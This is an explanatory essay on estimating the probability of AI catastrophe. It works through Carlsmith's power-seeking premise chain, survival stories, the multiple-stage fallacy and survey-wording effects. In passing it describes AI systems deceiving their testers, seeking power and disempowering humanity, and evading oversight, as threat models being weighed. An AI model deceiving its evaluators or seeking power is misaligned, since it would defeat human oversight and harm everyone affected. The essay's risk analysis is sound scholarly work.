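| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility: people can build APS systems at a realistic cost | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
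| Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but still look attractive to release | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| Power-Seeking: some released systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 0.95 | 0.051 |

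The six figures multiply to about 5%. The two lowest, for Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, reduce the product most. Carlsmith expects fully aligned systems to be hard to build, but he also expects testing to reveal many problems, and developers to have good reasons not to release a system they don't trust. Still, a system might deceive its testers, or be so useful that someone releases it despite the risk. He gives Disempowerment 0.40 because the world might respond to a failure that does $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, in time to prevent the loss of all human power.

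Dividing 0.051 by any number in the last column gives the risk if every premise down to that row is true. Carlsmith's same estimates therefore imply a risk of about 8% if people can build APS systems, 10% if there are also strong incentives to do so, 25% if alignment is also difficult, and 38% if AI systems have also done $1 trillion of damage.

He encourages readers to replace his figure for Possibility with their own, since his report doesn't argue for it. Someone who now puts it at 0.95 would get a total of 7.5%. That calculation keeps the other five figures the same, which may be a mistake. If APS systems arrive early, researchers will have had less time to learn how to align them, and there will be more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong.

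The estimate would rise with each premise that came true. Carlsmith, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), explains that someone who thinks a likely event carries a small risk can expect to become more worried before feeling safer. But there are limits to this. For example, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. The chain is consistent with this kind of limit. The first three premises have a 0.208 chance, or 1 in 4.8, of all being true, and if they are, the estimate rises by a factor of 4.8, from 5% to 25%.

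### How firm the 5% is

When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

The note doesn't give new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed. Doubling Alignment Difficulty from 0.40 to 0.80 would have been enough by itself, but so would much smaller changes to several premises. For example, 0.74, 0.91, 0.46, 0.74, 0.46 and 0.95 multiply to 10%, and none is more than 0.11 above the original. Someone could easily make all these changes without feeling they had changed their mind about any one premise.

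### Why each figure must assume the earlier premises

The multiplication is the product rule applied repeatedly. For three premises, it is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Suppose someone instead fills in the Power-Seeking row with the unconditional probability that AI systems will seek power and cause $1 trillion of damage by 2070. If this can happen only when the first three premises are true, that probability is 0.135 on Carlsmith's figures. Using 0.135 in place of 0.65 would wrongly lower the total from 5.1% to 1.1%, because it counts the first three premises twice, once in their own rows and again in the 0.135.

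Carlsmith's appendix shows how a premise's probability depends on the premises before it. He shortens the chain to three premises by leaving out Incentives and merging the last three. He then lowers Alignment Difficulty from 0.40 to 0.35, because he expects that without strong incentives, fewer misaligned systems would look attractive enough to release. If 0.35 is an average over futures with strong incentives (80% of them, at 0.40) and futures without (20%), the probability without strong incentives must be 0.15.

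The short chain is also a useful check on the long one. If all six premises are true, the three are too, so the short chain can't have a lower probability. Carlsmith's figures for it are 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, which multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the long chain's 5.1%. With the first two figures fixed, the last has to be at least 0.23 for the chains to be consistent. This is a rounding problem, much smaller than the uncertainty he describes, but the same check could catch a serious error in someone else's chain.

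If the six figures were unconditional, each covering all possible futures, readers couldn't work out the joint probability from them. Out of 100 futures, Alignment Difficulty would be true in 40 and Disempowerment in 40. If those were different futures, all six premises would never be true together. If they were the same 40, the other four premises could also be true in all of them. The joint probability could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.40. Multiplying the figures would give the right answer if the premises were independent, meaning that the truth of some made no difference to the probability of the others, but they clearly aren't.

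### Disputing a premise

Thorstad restates the premises unconditionally and mentions the change in a footnote. He wants to dispute the premises, so he doesn't need to multiply their probabilities. His main target is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with many different goals will all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He accepts that something can be useful for many goals, but denies that agents will therefore pursue it whatever the consequences. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires AI systems that care so little about anything else that they would disempower everyone.

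To lower a figure in the chain, a critic has to show that the premise is unlikely even if the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith could agree that $1 trillion of damage from power-seeking AI is unlikely, at 0.135 overall, and still keep his conditional probability of 0.65. Some of Thorstad's argument meets this standard, because it concerns how far misaligned systems would go once they existed. A reader persuaded to cut Disempowerment from 0.40 to 0.10 would get a total of 1.3%. That reader might also lower Alignment Difficulty, since Thorstad doubts that goals will go wrong as badly as Carlsmith's argument requires.

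### Premises that all seem nearly certain

By Adams's rule, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. If six premises each have a probability of 0.95, their uncertainties of 0.05 add up to 0.30, so they guarantee only that the conclusion's probability is at least 0.70.

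| Premises, each at 0.95 | Minimum by Adams's rule | Minimum if each figure assumes the earlier premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 |

Adams's minimum is lower because it allows for the worst case, in which no two premises are false in the same future. If six premises are each false in a different 5 of 100 futures, all six are true in only 70.

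Under Adams's rule, an author who wants to be 95% sure of a conclusion that depends on six premises needs the premises' probabilities to average more than 0.99. The uncertainties of Carlsmith's premises add up to 2.15. A total of 1 or more guarantees nothing about the conclusion, so the rule doesn't help with a chain like his, and the estimate depends entirely on the conditional probabilities.

Multiplying the conditional probabilities in a chain gives a minimum probability for the conclusion, which can be true even when some of the premises are false. A low product is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. Long chains are also prone to the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people give each stage too low a probability.

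### Scenarios outside the chain

Carlsmith describes his 5% as a lower bound because the chain of premises leaves out some catastrophes. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident. A system that isn't quite an APS system might seek power anyway. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, raising the total to 6% or 7%, but he calls this adjustment especially unprincipled.

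We can roughly check one of these cases with his own figures. The chance that people can build APS systems, have no strong incentives to do so, and find alignment difficult is 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.15, or about 2%. If such futures are as dangerous as the matching ones with strong incentives, about a quarter of them end in catastrophe, which adds half a percentage point. The other cases would have to make up the rest.

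By the law of total probability, adding one or two percentage points means assuming that the probability of a catastrophe is between 1% and 2% if at least one premise is false. Carlsmith's allowance covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves, so it leaves out, for example, people who use AI to seize power.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider a wider set of causes: misaligned systems, people who misuse AI, failures inside organizations, and competition that leads to unsafe releases. They also describe a slow route, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can't take them back. This route could end in permanent disempowerment without ever causing $1 trillion of damage, in which case Carlsmith's Power-Seeking premise would be false. They warn that blocking one route doesn't settle the overall risk, and they object to multiplying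 the same list of factors for every route. An author who worries about misuse should write a separate chain of premises for it, since misuse could cause a catastrophe even if alignment were easy.

Adding the probabilities of several chains can count the same future twice. To avoid this, the author should estimate the second chain's probability assuming the first doesn't happen. For example, if a chain for misaligned AI has a probability of 5%, and a chain for misuse has a probability of 3% in the remaining futures, the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 7.9%.

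### Starting from survival

An author can also list the ways in which humanity might survive, and ask how likely they all are to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use four such "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
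- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any systems that do have the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare the stories to four coins, which may be biased. Humanity tosses the coins one at a time until one lands heads, in which case it survives. If all four land tails, it is destroyed. The probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each calculated assuming the earlier stories have failed.

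The authors think each story faces a serious challenge. They cite recent progress in AI, and the money and talent going into it, as evidence against a technical plateau. A lasting ban would need every country to agree, although each has reasons to keep developing AI. Alignment has to overcome conflicts between people and AI over resources and control. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, because even small risks add up.

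The next table recomputes their examples. The first four columns of numbers show the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| Imagined person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chances of failure, multiplied | Destruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01% |
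| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 65.6% |

"AI Survival Stories", by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, calculates its totals correctly but misdescribes them in two places. A caption multiplies the chances of success, which would give the strong optimist a 66% chance of destruction. It also gives the strong optimist's probability of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's. That is actually the ratio for destruction, because the pessimist's 65.61% is 6,561 times the optimist's 0.01%. Their probabilities of survival are 34.39% for the pessimist and 99.99% for the optimist, so the optimist's is only about three times as high. Both errors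 remain in the published version.

The preprint by Cappelen and colleagues also describes a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each of the four stories a 5% to 25% chance and so puts the probability of destruction between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316. Five stories at 25% would give 24%.

### How confident an optimist has to be

"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the risk of destruction is significant, at least 5% or so, and that anyone who denies this must be unreasonably confident in the survival stories. For example, the paper supposes that the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the risk below 5%, alignment and oversight must then together have more than a 75% chance of doing so if both plateaus fail.

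Two stories at 50% each are enough to reach 75%, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.75. In the table, the moderate optimist gives each story a 50% chance and gets 6.25%. Raising each chance to 53% brings the total down to 4.9%, so someone can get below 5% without great confidence in any one story. A stronger objection to the optimist is that it's hard to be 53% confident in oversight after supposing that the other three stories have failed.

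That supposition makes a large difference. The paper notes that conflict between people and AI systems would make both alignment and oversight harder. Suppose the moderate optimist gives oversight a 50% chance of success overall, but only 20% if extremely powerful systems exist and are misaligned. The risk of destruction is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%, instead of 6.25%. Forgetting to condition on the earlier failures understates the risk, as forgetting to condition on the earlier premises can in Carlsmith's chain.

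### A lower bound and an upper bound

In a commentary on the survival stories, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that an author who lists routes to catastrophe will probably miss some and so underestimate the risk, while an author who lists routes to survival will probably overestimate it for the same reason. He concludes that chains like Carlsmith's give a lower bound for the risk, that survival stories give an upper bound, and that people should use both.

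Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. Neither plateau story applies, because AI has become extremely powerful, and alignment doesn't fully apply, because many of the systems are misaligned. Cappelen and colleagues had counted such cases as oversight, but Dung objects that people might have no control over these systems. He compares this to the present, when no single human can destroy humanity and large groups that wanted to would struggle to coordinate.

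Dung thinks that adding a fifth story called "anything else that saves us", to make the list complete by definition, achieves little. Nobody can estimate the chance of a story without some idea of what happens in it. For the same reason, defining oversight broadly enough to include the world with many AI systems doesn't help if the person estimating the chance of oversight never thought about that world.

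In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, and they willingly add the world with many AI systems as a fifth story. They aren't sure how safe that world would be. If the systems bargain, the aligned ones might secure a share of the world's resources, and humanity would survive. But the systems might fight instead, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, or the aligned ones might be weaker because making an AI safe also makes it less capable.

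They doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. Suppose you want to know whether a friend will come to your party. You list the usual reasons for not coming, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate how likely each one is. You may have missed a reason, but if your friend doesn't come, the reason will probably be on your list.

The size of the overestimate depends on another conditional probability, the chance that something else saves humanity if all four stories fail. If that chance is 10%, the pessimist's 66% should be 59%. If it is 50%, the 66% should be 33%. The party analogy supports a low figure only if people know the ways of surviving powerful AI about as well as they know the reasons for missing a party. Nobody has seen a civilization survive the arrival of superhuman AI, while people have seen friends miss many parties, so the list seems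 less complete than a 10% figure implies.

Both bounds also depend on the figures in each list being right. If Carlsmith's 0.40 for Disempowerment is too high, his total could be above the true risk even though he left out some scenarios. The upper bound also requires that every future counted as survival be free of the catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over a race to build AI, without anyone building a very powerful system. An author who counts every technical plateau as survival will miss that war, and the upper bound could then be too low.

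### When the bounds cross

If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates is wrong. Dung suggests using this as a test. Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% would seem to fail it.

Anyone trying to reconcile the two estimates should check that both are about the same outcome before changing either number. Carlsmith's estimate is for 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. The longer period makes the conflict worse, because a catastrophe can't be less likely over a period that includes the shorter one. But the definitions of catastrophe also differ. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI systems rule but leave people free in their personal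 lives. That future would probably count as a catastrophe in Carlsmith's chain. If such futures have a probability of at least about 4%, both estimates can be right.

The test also needs two separate sets of judgments. Carlsmith's appendix restates his six premises as ways of avoiding catastrophe and gets a 95% chance that humanity avoids it. He did this to reduce the effect of pessimistic wording, but he made his figures consistent across the two versions. Each new figure is 1 minus the original, such as a 35% chance that people can't build APS systems and, if they can, a 20% chance that there are no strong incentives to do so. The two totals therefore have to agree, so their agreement isn't evidence for his original 5% estimate of catastrophe.

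### Both methods on the running example

Here is how the forecaster in the running example could use both methods for an AI catastrophe by 2040. As before, there are 100 equally likely futures, and a catastrophe kills more than 10% of the people alive. The forecaster starts with a chain:

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Futures left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capability trend continues to 2030 | 0.5 | 50 |
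| Companies release AI systems with dangerous goals | 0.5 | 25 |
| People fail to contain those systems | 0.6 | 15 |
| The systems cause a catastrophe by 2040 | 0.8 | 12 |

The lower bound is 12%. On another day, without looking at the chain, the forecaster lists survival stories:

| Survival story | Futures it saves | Futures left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trend stops, and no catastrophe follows | 48 of 100 | 52 |
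| The trend continues, companies release no systems with dangerous goals, and no catastrophe follows | 22 of 52 | 30 |
| Companies release systems with dangerous goals, but people contain them | 10 of 30 | 20 |

The upper bound is 20%. The forecaster's overall estimate of 17% lies between the two bounds because both lists leave out some futures. The chain omits 5 catastrophes, 2 in futures where the trend stops and 3 in which people misuse AI systems that have no dangerous goals of their own. The survival stories omit 3 futures in which people fail to contain the systems but too few people die for the outcome to count as a catastrophe.

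The first survival story includes the words "and no catastrophe follows" because 2 of the 50 futures in which the trend stops contain a catastrophe. If the forecaster had counted all 50 as survival, the upper bound would have been 18%, which is too low for a list with these omissions.

If the forecaster had been more hopeful on the second day and thought that people would contain the dangerous systems in 21 of the last 30 futures, only 9 futures would have been left, and the upper bound of 9% would conflict with the lower bound of 12%. Comparing the lists line by line shows that the conflict comes from the containment estimates. Companies release dangerous systems in 25 futures. People contain them in 10 of those futures (40%) in the chain, but in 21 (84%) in the hopeful list. The forecaster should settle on one estimate before publishing either bound.

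## Finding bias in a chain of premises

A premise chain can follow the product rule exactly and still give an answer that is much too low. In the best-known example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for US president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives them as Free-for-all, Heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, Winnowing, Delegate accumulation, and Endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Six 50% chances multiply to 1/64, or about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2%.

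By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Under Silver's method, a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages left him a 25% chance overall, but traders on prediction markets gave him about 74%.

Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was unreasonable in August, since unlikely things happen. The 25% is harder to defend, although the comparison is a little unfair because traders in March knew how large Trump's wins had been and which rivals had dropped out, while Silver in August could only suppose that Trump had somehow got that far. Silver also seems to have moved away from his own stage-by-stage method. Fortune (2016) reports that he was giving Trump 12% or 13% in early January, before any state had voted. Trump could have passed at most two stages by then, so the method implied at most about 6%.

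### Three faults

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used Silver's forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability. He describes three faults that lead to it.

One bias is failing to update on the earlier stages. When Silver estimated Trump's chances at the later stages, he was probably picturing the race as it looked in August, when he should have pictured it as it would look after Trump had won for months. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of updating is hard even for people who know they should do it, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than seeing it happen.

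Suppose there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes any stage with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, who passes any stage with probability 0.4. His probability of passing any stage, considered by itself, is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong, which raises his chances at the next one.

| Stage | Probability taken by itself | Probability if he has passed all earlier stages |
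| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| All six, multiplied | 1.6% | 11% |

After four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to what the markets gave him. The model is invented, so it proves nothing about the real race, but it shows how someone can be right about each stage on its own and still get a total that is seven times too low. In a post-mortem published in May 2016, Silver also argued for a higher starting probability, of 10% to 12%. Wang (2016) discusses this claim in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*.

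Another fault is ignoring other routes to the outcome, since a stage on the list may turn out to be unnecessary. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the supposed sixth stage, a fight at the party convention.

The remaining fault is avoiding probabilities near 0 and 1. To get roughly 74% from the last two stages, someone would have to give them about 90% and 80%, and people who have read about overconfidence may hesitate to go that high. Yet if they give each of six stages 0.8 when the right figure is 0.9, the total falls from 0.53 to 0.26, so their caution about each stage makes them too confident that the final outcome won't happen. Someone who wants a low answer can also keep adding stages.

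### In defense of stages

Yudkowsky concluded that people shouldn't reason in stages at all, which is a stronger conclusion than the three faults he identified can justify. The product rule is a theorem, so if every figure assumes that the earlier stages happened, the product is the probability that all the stages happen, however many there are. In the model above, the correct conditional figures multiply to the correct 11%.

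Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had in fact estimated each probability assuming that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business covered only futures in which society hadn't collapsed. He had left out other routes to success because he knew of none that was nearly as likely. He also denied wanting a low answer, saying he had hoped cryonics would work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

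Kaufman accepted that it is hard to update far enough, and that this is a reason to take staged predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example that, on Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to and including the years in storage. If it did, there must be some explanation. Perhaps cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later obstacles less likely too. It is hard to search for such explanations at each of about thirty steps.

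Kaufman's best evidence for estimating in stages comes from business. Companies often estimate how many people will buy a product by estimating the share who complete each step toward buying it, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall share. But these companies can usually measure each step among people who completed the earlier ones, so their data give them the conditional probabilities they need. Nobody has data like that for a chain of premises about AI catastrophe.

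### Soares's objection to Carlsmith's chain

All three faults came up in a long exchange over Carlsmith's six premises. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and Carlsmith added replies throughout. Soares gave a 77% chance that all the premises in Carlsmith's shorter, three-premise chain are true, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, and thought even 77% was too low.

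Carlsmith and Soares disagreed partly about how to update on earlier premises. Carlsmith gave a probability of 0.40 that humanity would lose all power to AI, given that AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage. Soares thought few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a world that reached this point would probably be lost. Carlsmith was sympathetic and had been considering changing a figure to reflect this connection. They disagreed more about how people would respond to a disaster that fell short of killing everyone. Soares cited COVID-19, which cost about $10 trillion, and predicted that it would not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but also mentioned the reactions to two much smaller disasters, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

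In his replies, Carlsmith doubts that other routes to catastrophe account for anything close to half the risk. If he is right, the total risk is below about 10% on his original figures.

Soares also suspected that Carlsmith's figures were too close to 50%. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each premise will drift toward 50%. Assigning 50% to every premise gives a total of 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. If the drift were strong, Carlsmith's shorter chain should have given a much higher total than his longer one, but it gave 4.6% and the longer one gave 5.1%. This is only weak evidence against the drift, because he could compare the two chains while choosing the figures.

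Soares's own figures show the drift better. He was writing about the fallacy when he gave 77% for the three premises, then quickly estimated all six and got 69%. He was certain that there would be strong incentives to build the systems, so adding that premise should have changed nothing. But his figure for alignment being difficult fell from 95% to 90%, and splitting the last premise into three reduced that premise's figure from 95% to about 90%.

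### Which outcome is the default?

Soares's deeper complaint was that Carlsmith's format makes survival the default, because catastrophe is avoided if any one of the six premises fails. Carlsmith restated his premises as ways of avoiding catastrophe, but the structure stayed the same. Someone who gives 50% to each of six ways to survive will conclude that survival is 98% likely.

Soares suggested a chain in which survival requires several things to go right. To survive to 2070, humanity perhaps needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%), and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He offered the figures as an illustration, not as his own view.

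Carlsmith replied that the estimate then depends on whether humanity needs all three. For example, humanity might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. If it has a 30% chance of survival when at least one of the three is missing, its total chance rises from 22.5% to about 46%.

He also argued that some claims do require many things to happen, and that people should choose premises that reflect this. "Next New Year's Day, you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery" is an extremely unlikely prediction, and splitting it up shows why. Refusing to split a claim can hide how much it requires. When several premises share a cause, Carlsmith would make the cause a premise of its own, such as "Trump is a really effective campaigner". In the model above, this means estimating the strong and weak candidates separately, which gives the right answer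 without difficult updating. In an argument about AI, "alignment is much harder than most researchers expect" could be such a premise.

Commenting on Cappelen and colleagues' paper about survival stories, Vredenburgh writes that debates about AI risk usually start by assuming that humanity survives, and that the paper reverses this default. Dung recommends using both starting points because neither is neutral.

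### A staged estimate of 2.6%

A more recent dispute began with a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. To reach this figure, the reviewer listed five ways to avoid catastrophe and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes the estimate in full.

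| How humanity avoids catastrophe | Probability if the earlier ways fail | Futures left, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 900 |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 270 |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 81 |
| AI systems do something alarming, and people shut them down | 60% | 32 |
| AI systems can't defeat humanity | 20% | 26 |

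Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, since his figures were explicitly conditional. He thought Silver's case was different because someone who had won the first three stages would obviously be likely to win the rest. He added that people make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply the probabilities that an argument requires.

Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but argued that calling the figures conditional doesn't make them conditional. Ordinary training and better alignment methods could have been one stage, which would need a 91% chance of success to give the same total. Many of the reasons for optimism about better methods, such as using reinforcement learning to shape an AI's drives, were also reasons to expect ordinary training to work, but by that stage we are supposing that ordinary training didn't work.

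To see how this kind of double counting could affect the total, suppose alignment is easy in 70 of 100 futures and hard in the other 30. Ordinary training works in 65 of the easy futures and 5 of the hard ones, so it works in 70 overall, which matches the table. Better methods would work in 90% of easy futures and 20% of hard ones, which averages to 69% across all 100, close to the 70% in the table. But 25 of the 30 futures in which ordinary training fails are hard, so better methods would work in only 32% of those 30. Replacing the second 70% in the table with 32% raises the total from 2.6% to 5.9%.

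Harms also listed other routes to disaster. The stages leave out people misusing AI, which Bentham's Bulldog had separately put at about 8%. They also don't account well for a slow loss of human control through economic competition.

Much of the disagreement between Bentham's Bulldog and Harms would remain even if both used a perfect method for multiplying probabilities, because it is about what today's AI models are like. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they are mostly friendly, while Harms thinks they only look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm.

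### The same error in reverse

Authors who want a high estimate can list many routes to disaster and slightly overstate the probability of each. The table compares the two errors. Each route's figure is its probability if none of the earlier routes has happened.

| Number of stages or routes | All stages happen, at 0.9 each | At 0.8 each | At least one route happens, at 0.02 each | At 0.05 each |
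| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

With six routes, giving each a 5% chance instead of 2% more than doubles the total risk. Few people can tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance of something that has never happened. Long lists, like long chains, are persuasive because a reader who checks the items one at a time won't find any of them outrageous.

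Harms gives an example of bias toward doom, the opposite of the bias he was criticizing. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive each year. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving it is reasonable. But a 99% chance for each of the hundred years gives a 63% chance that everyone dies during the century.

Failing to update also causes bias here. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is completely safe, and a 50% chance that it carries a 2% risk each year. The risk in the first year is then 1%. If humanity survives for 67 years, until 2093, the safe world becomes more likely, and the risk for that year falls to 0.4%. The risk over the whole century is 43%, which is still very high, but 20 percentage points lower than if the risk stayed at 1% every year.

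### How wording changes an estimate

In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described a closely related effect in their support theory. The theory holds that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The probability someone gives to A over B is the support for A divided by the total support for both, where support is how strong the evidence for a description seems. Listing the parts of an event, which they called unpacking, tends to increase its support. In one of their experiments, people estimated the probability that a death had a natural cause. The average estimate was 58% when the question was about natural causes as a whole, but the estimates added up to 73% when it was split into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes.

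Unpacking can also lower an estimate if the listed parts are unusual examples. In later experiments, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" to be less likely than death from disease. A list of exotic AI disasters might therefore make catastrophe seem less likely than a plain question would.

Surveys of AI researchers show what may be a similar effect. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked different groups about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". No one saw more than one of these versions:

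| Cause named in the question | People | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the question about control should have drawn lower answers than the broader question about AI advances. Instead, its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. The medians were the same in the 2022 survey, when much smaller groups answered the same two questions.

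The doubling probably exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can make the median jump from one to the other. The means differ by only about three percentage points, though chance alone would rarely produce a gap that size in groups this large.

Unpacking may explain the gap, since the question about control gives people a specific story to imagine. Some researchers may also have read that question as conditional and answered with the probability that an inability to control AI, if it occurred, would cause extinction. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

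*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the 2023 figures with answers from 241 AI models to the broad question. The models' median was 10%, twice the researchers' 5%. But the models' prompt also described four possible causes, with examples, and asked which was most likely. The researchers' question listed no causes, so some of the difference could come from the wording.

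The effects can be far larger among people with less expertise. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on which of two ways the question was asked, and they gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events.

### Does splitting a question improve accuracy?

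The best experiments on this use quantities whose true values researchers can look up. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate such quantities, either directly or by estimating the parts and multiplying them. Splitting the problem up helped when the answer was a very large number that people knew little about, but it often made estimates of other quantities worse.

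Some good forecasters also split questions into stages. Yudkowsky's critics quoted a comment by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters there used stages "all the time". This is an anecdote, and most of the tournament's questions resolved within a year or so, which gave forecasters a chance to learn from their mistakes.

Neither kind of evidence carries over easily to AI catastrophe. People know little about the probability of a catastrophe, but it can't be larger than 1, and nobody can look up the answer. An author who splits it up should do so to let readers find where they disagree, and then check the overall probability in other ways.

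### Four tests for a chain

The simplest check is to estimate the outcome directly before building the chain. In the running example, the forecaster's direct estimate is 17% and the chain gives 12%. The catastrophes that the chain leaves out explain the difference. If the direct estimate had been 30%, the forecaster would need to recheck at least one judgment. The direct estimate isn't necessarily better. Kaufman wrote in a reply to Yudkowsky's post that two friends had mostly convinced him about cryonics, though it still seemed unlikely to him, and that he became much more skeptical when he estimated the probabilities of the steps.

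An author can also merge neighboring premises into one and estimate its probability directly. The forecaster gives 0.6 to people failing to contain dangerous AI systems and 0.8 to those systems then causing a catastrophe, for a product of 0.48. On another day, the forecaster could estimate how likely a catastrophe is if companies release such systems. An answer of 0.6 instead of 0.48 would raise the chain's total from 12% to 15%. Asking someone who hasn't seen the original figures is better, since an author who remembers them will tend to make the answers match.

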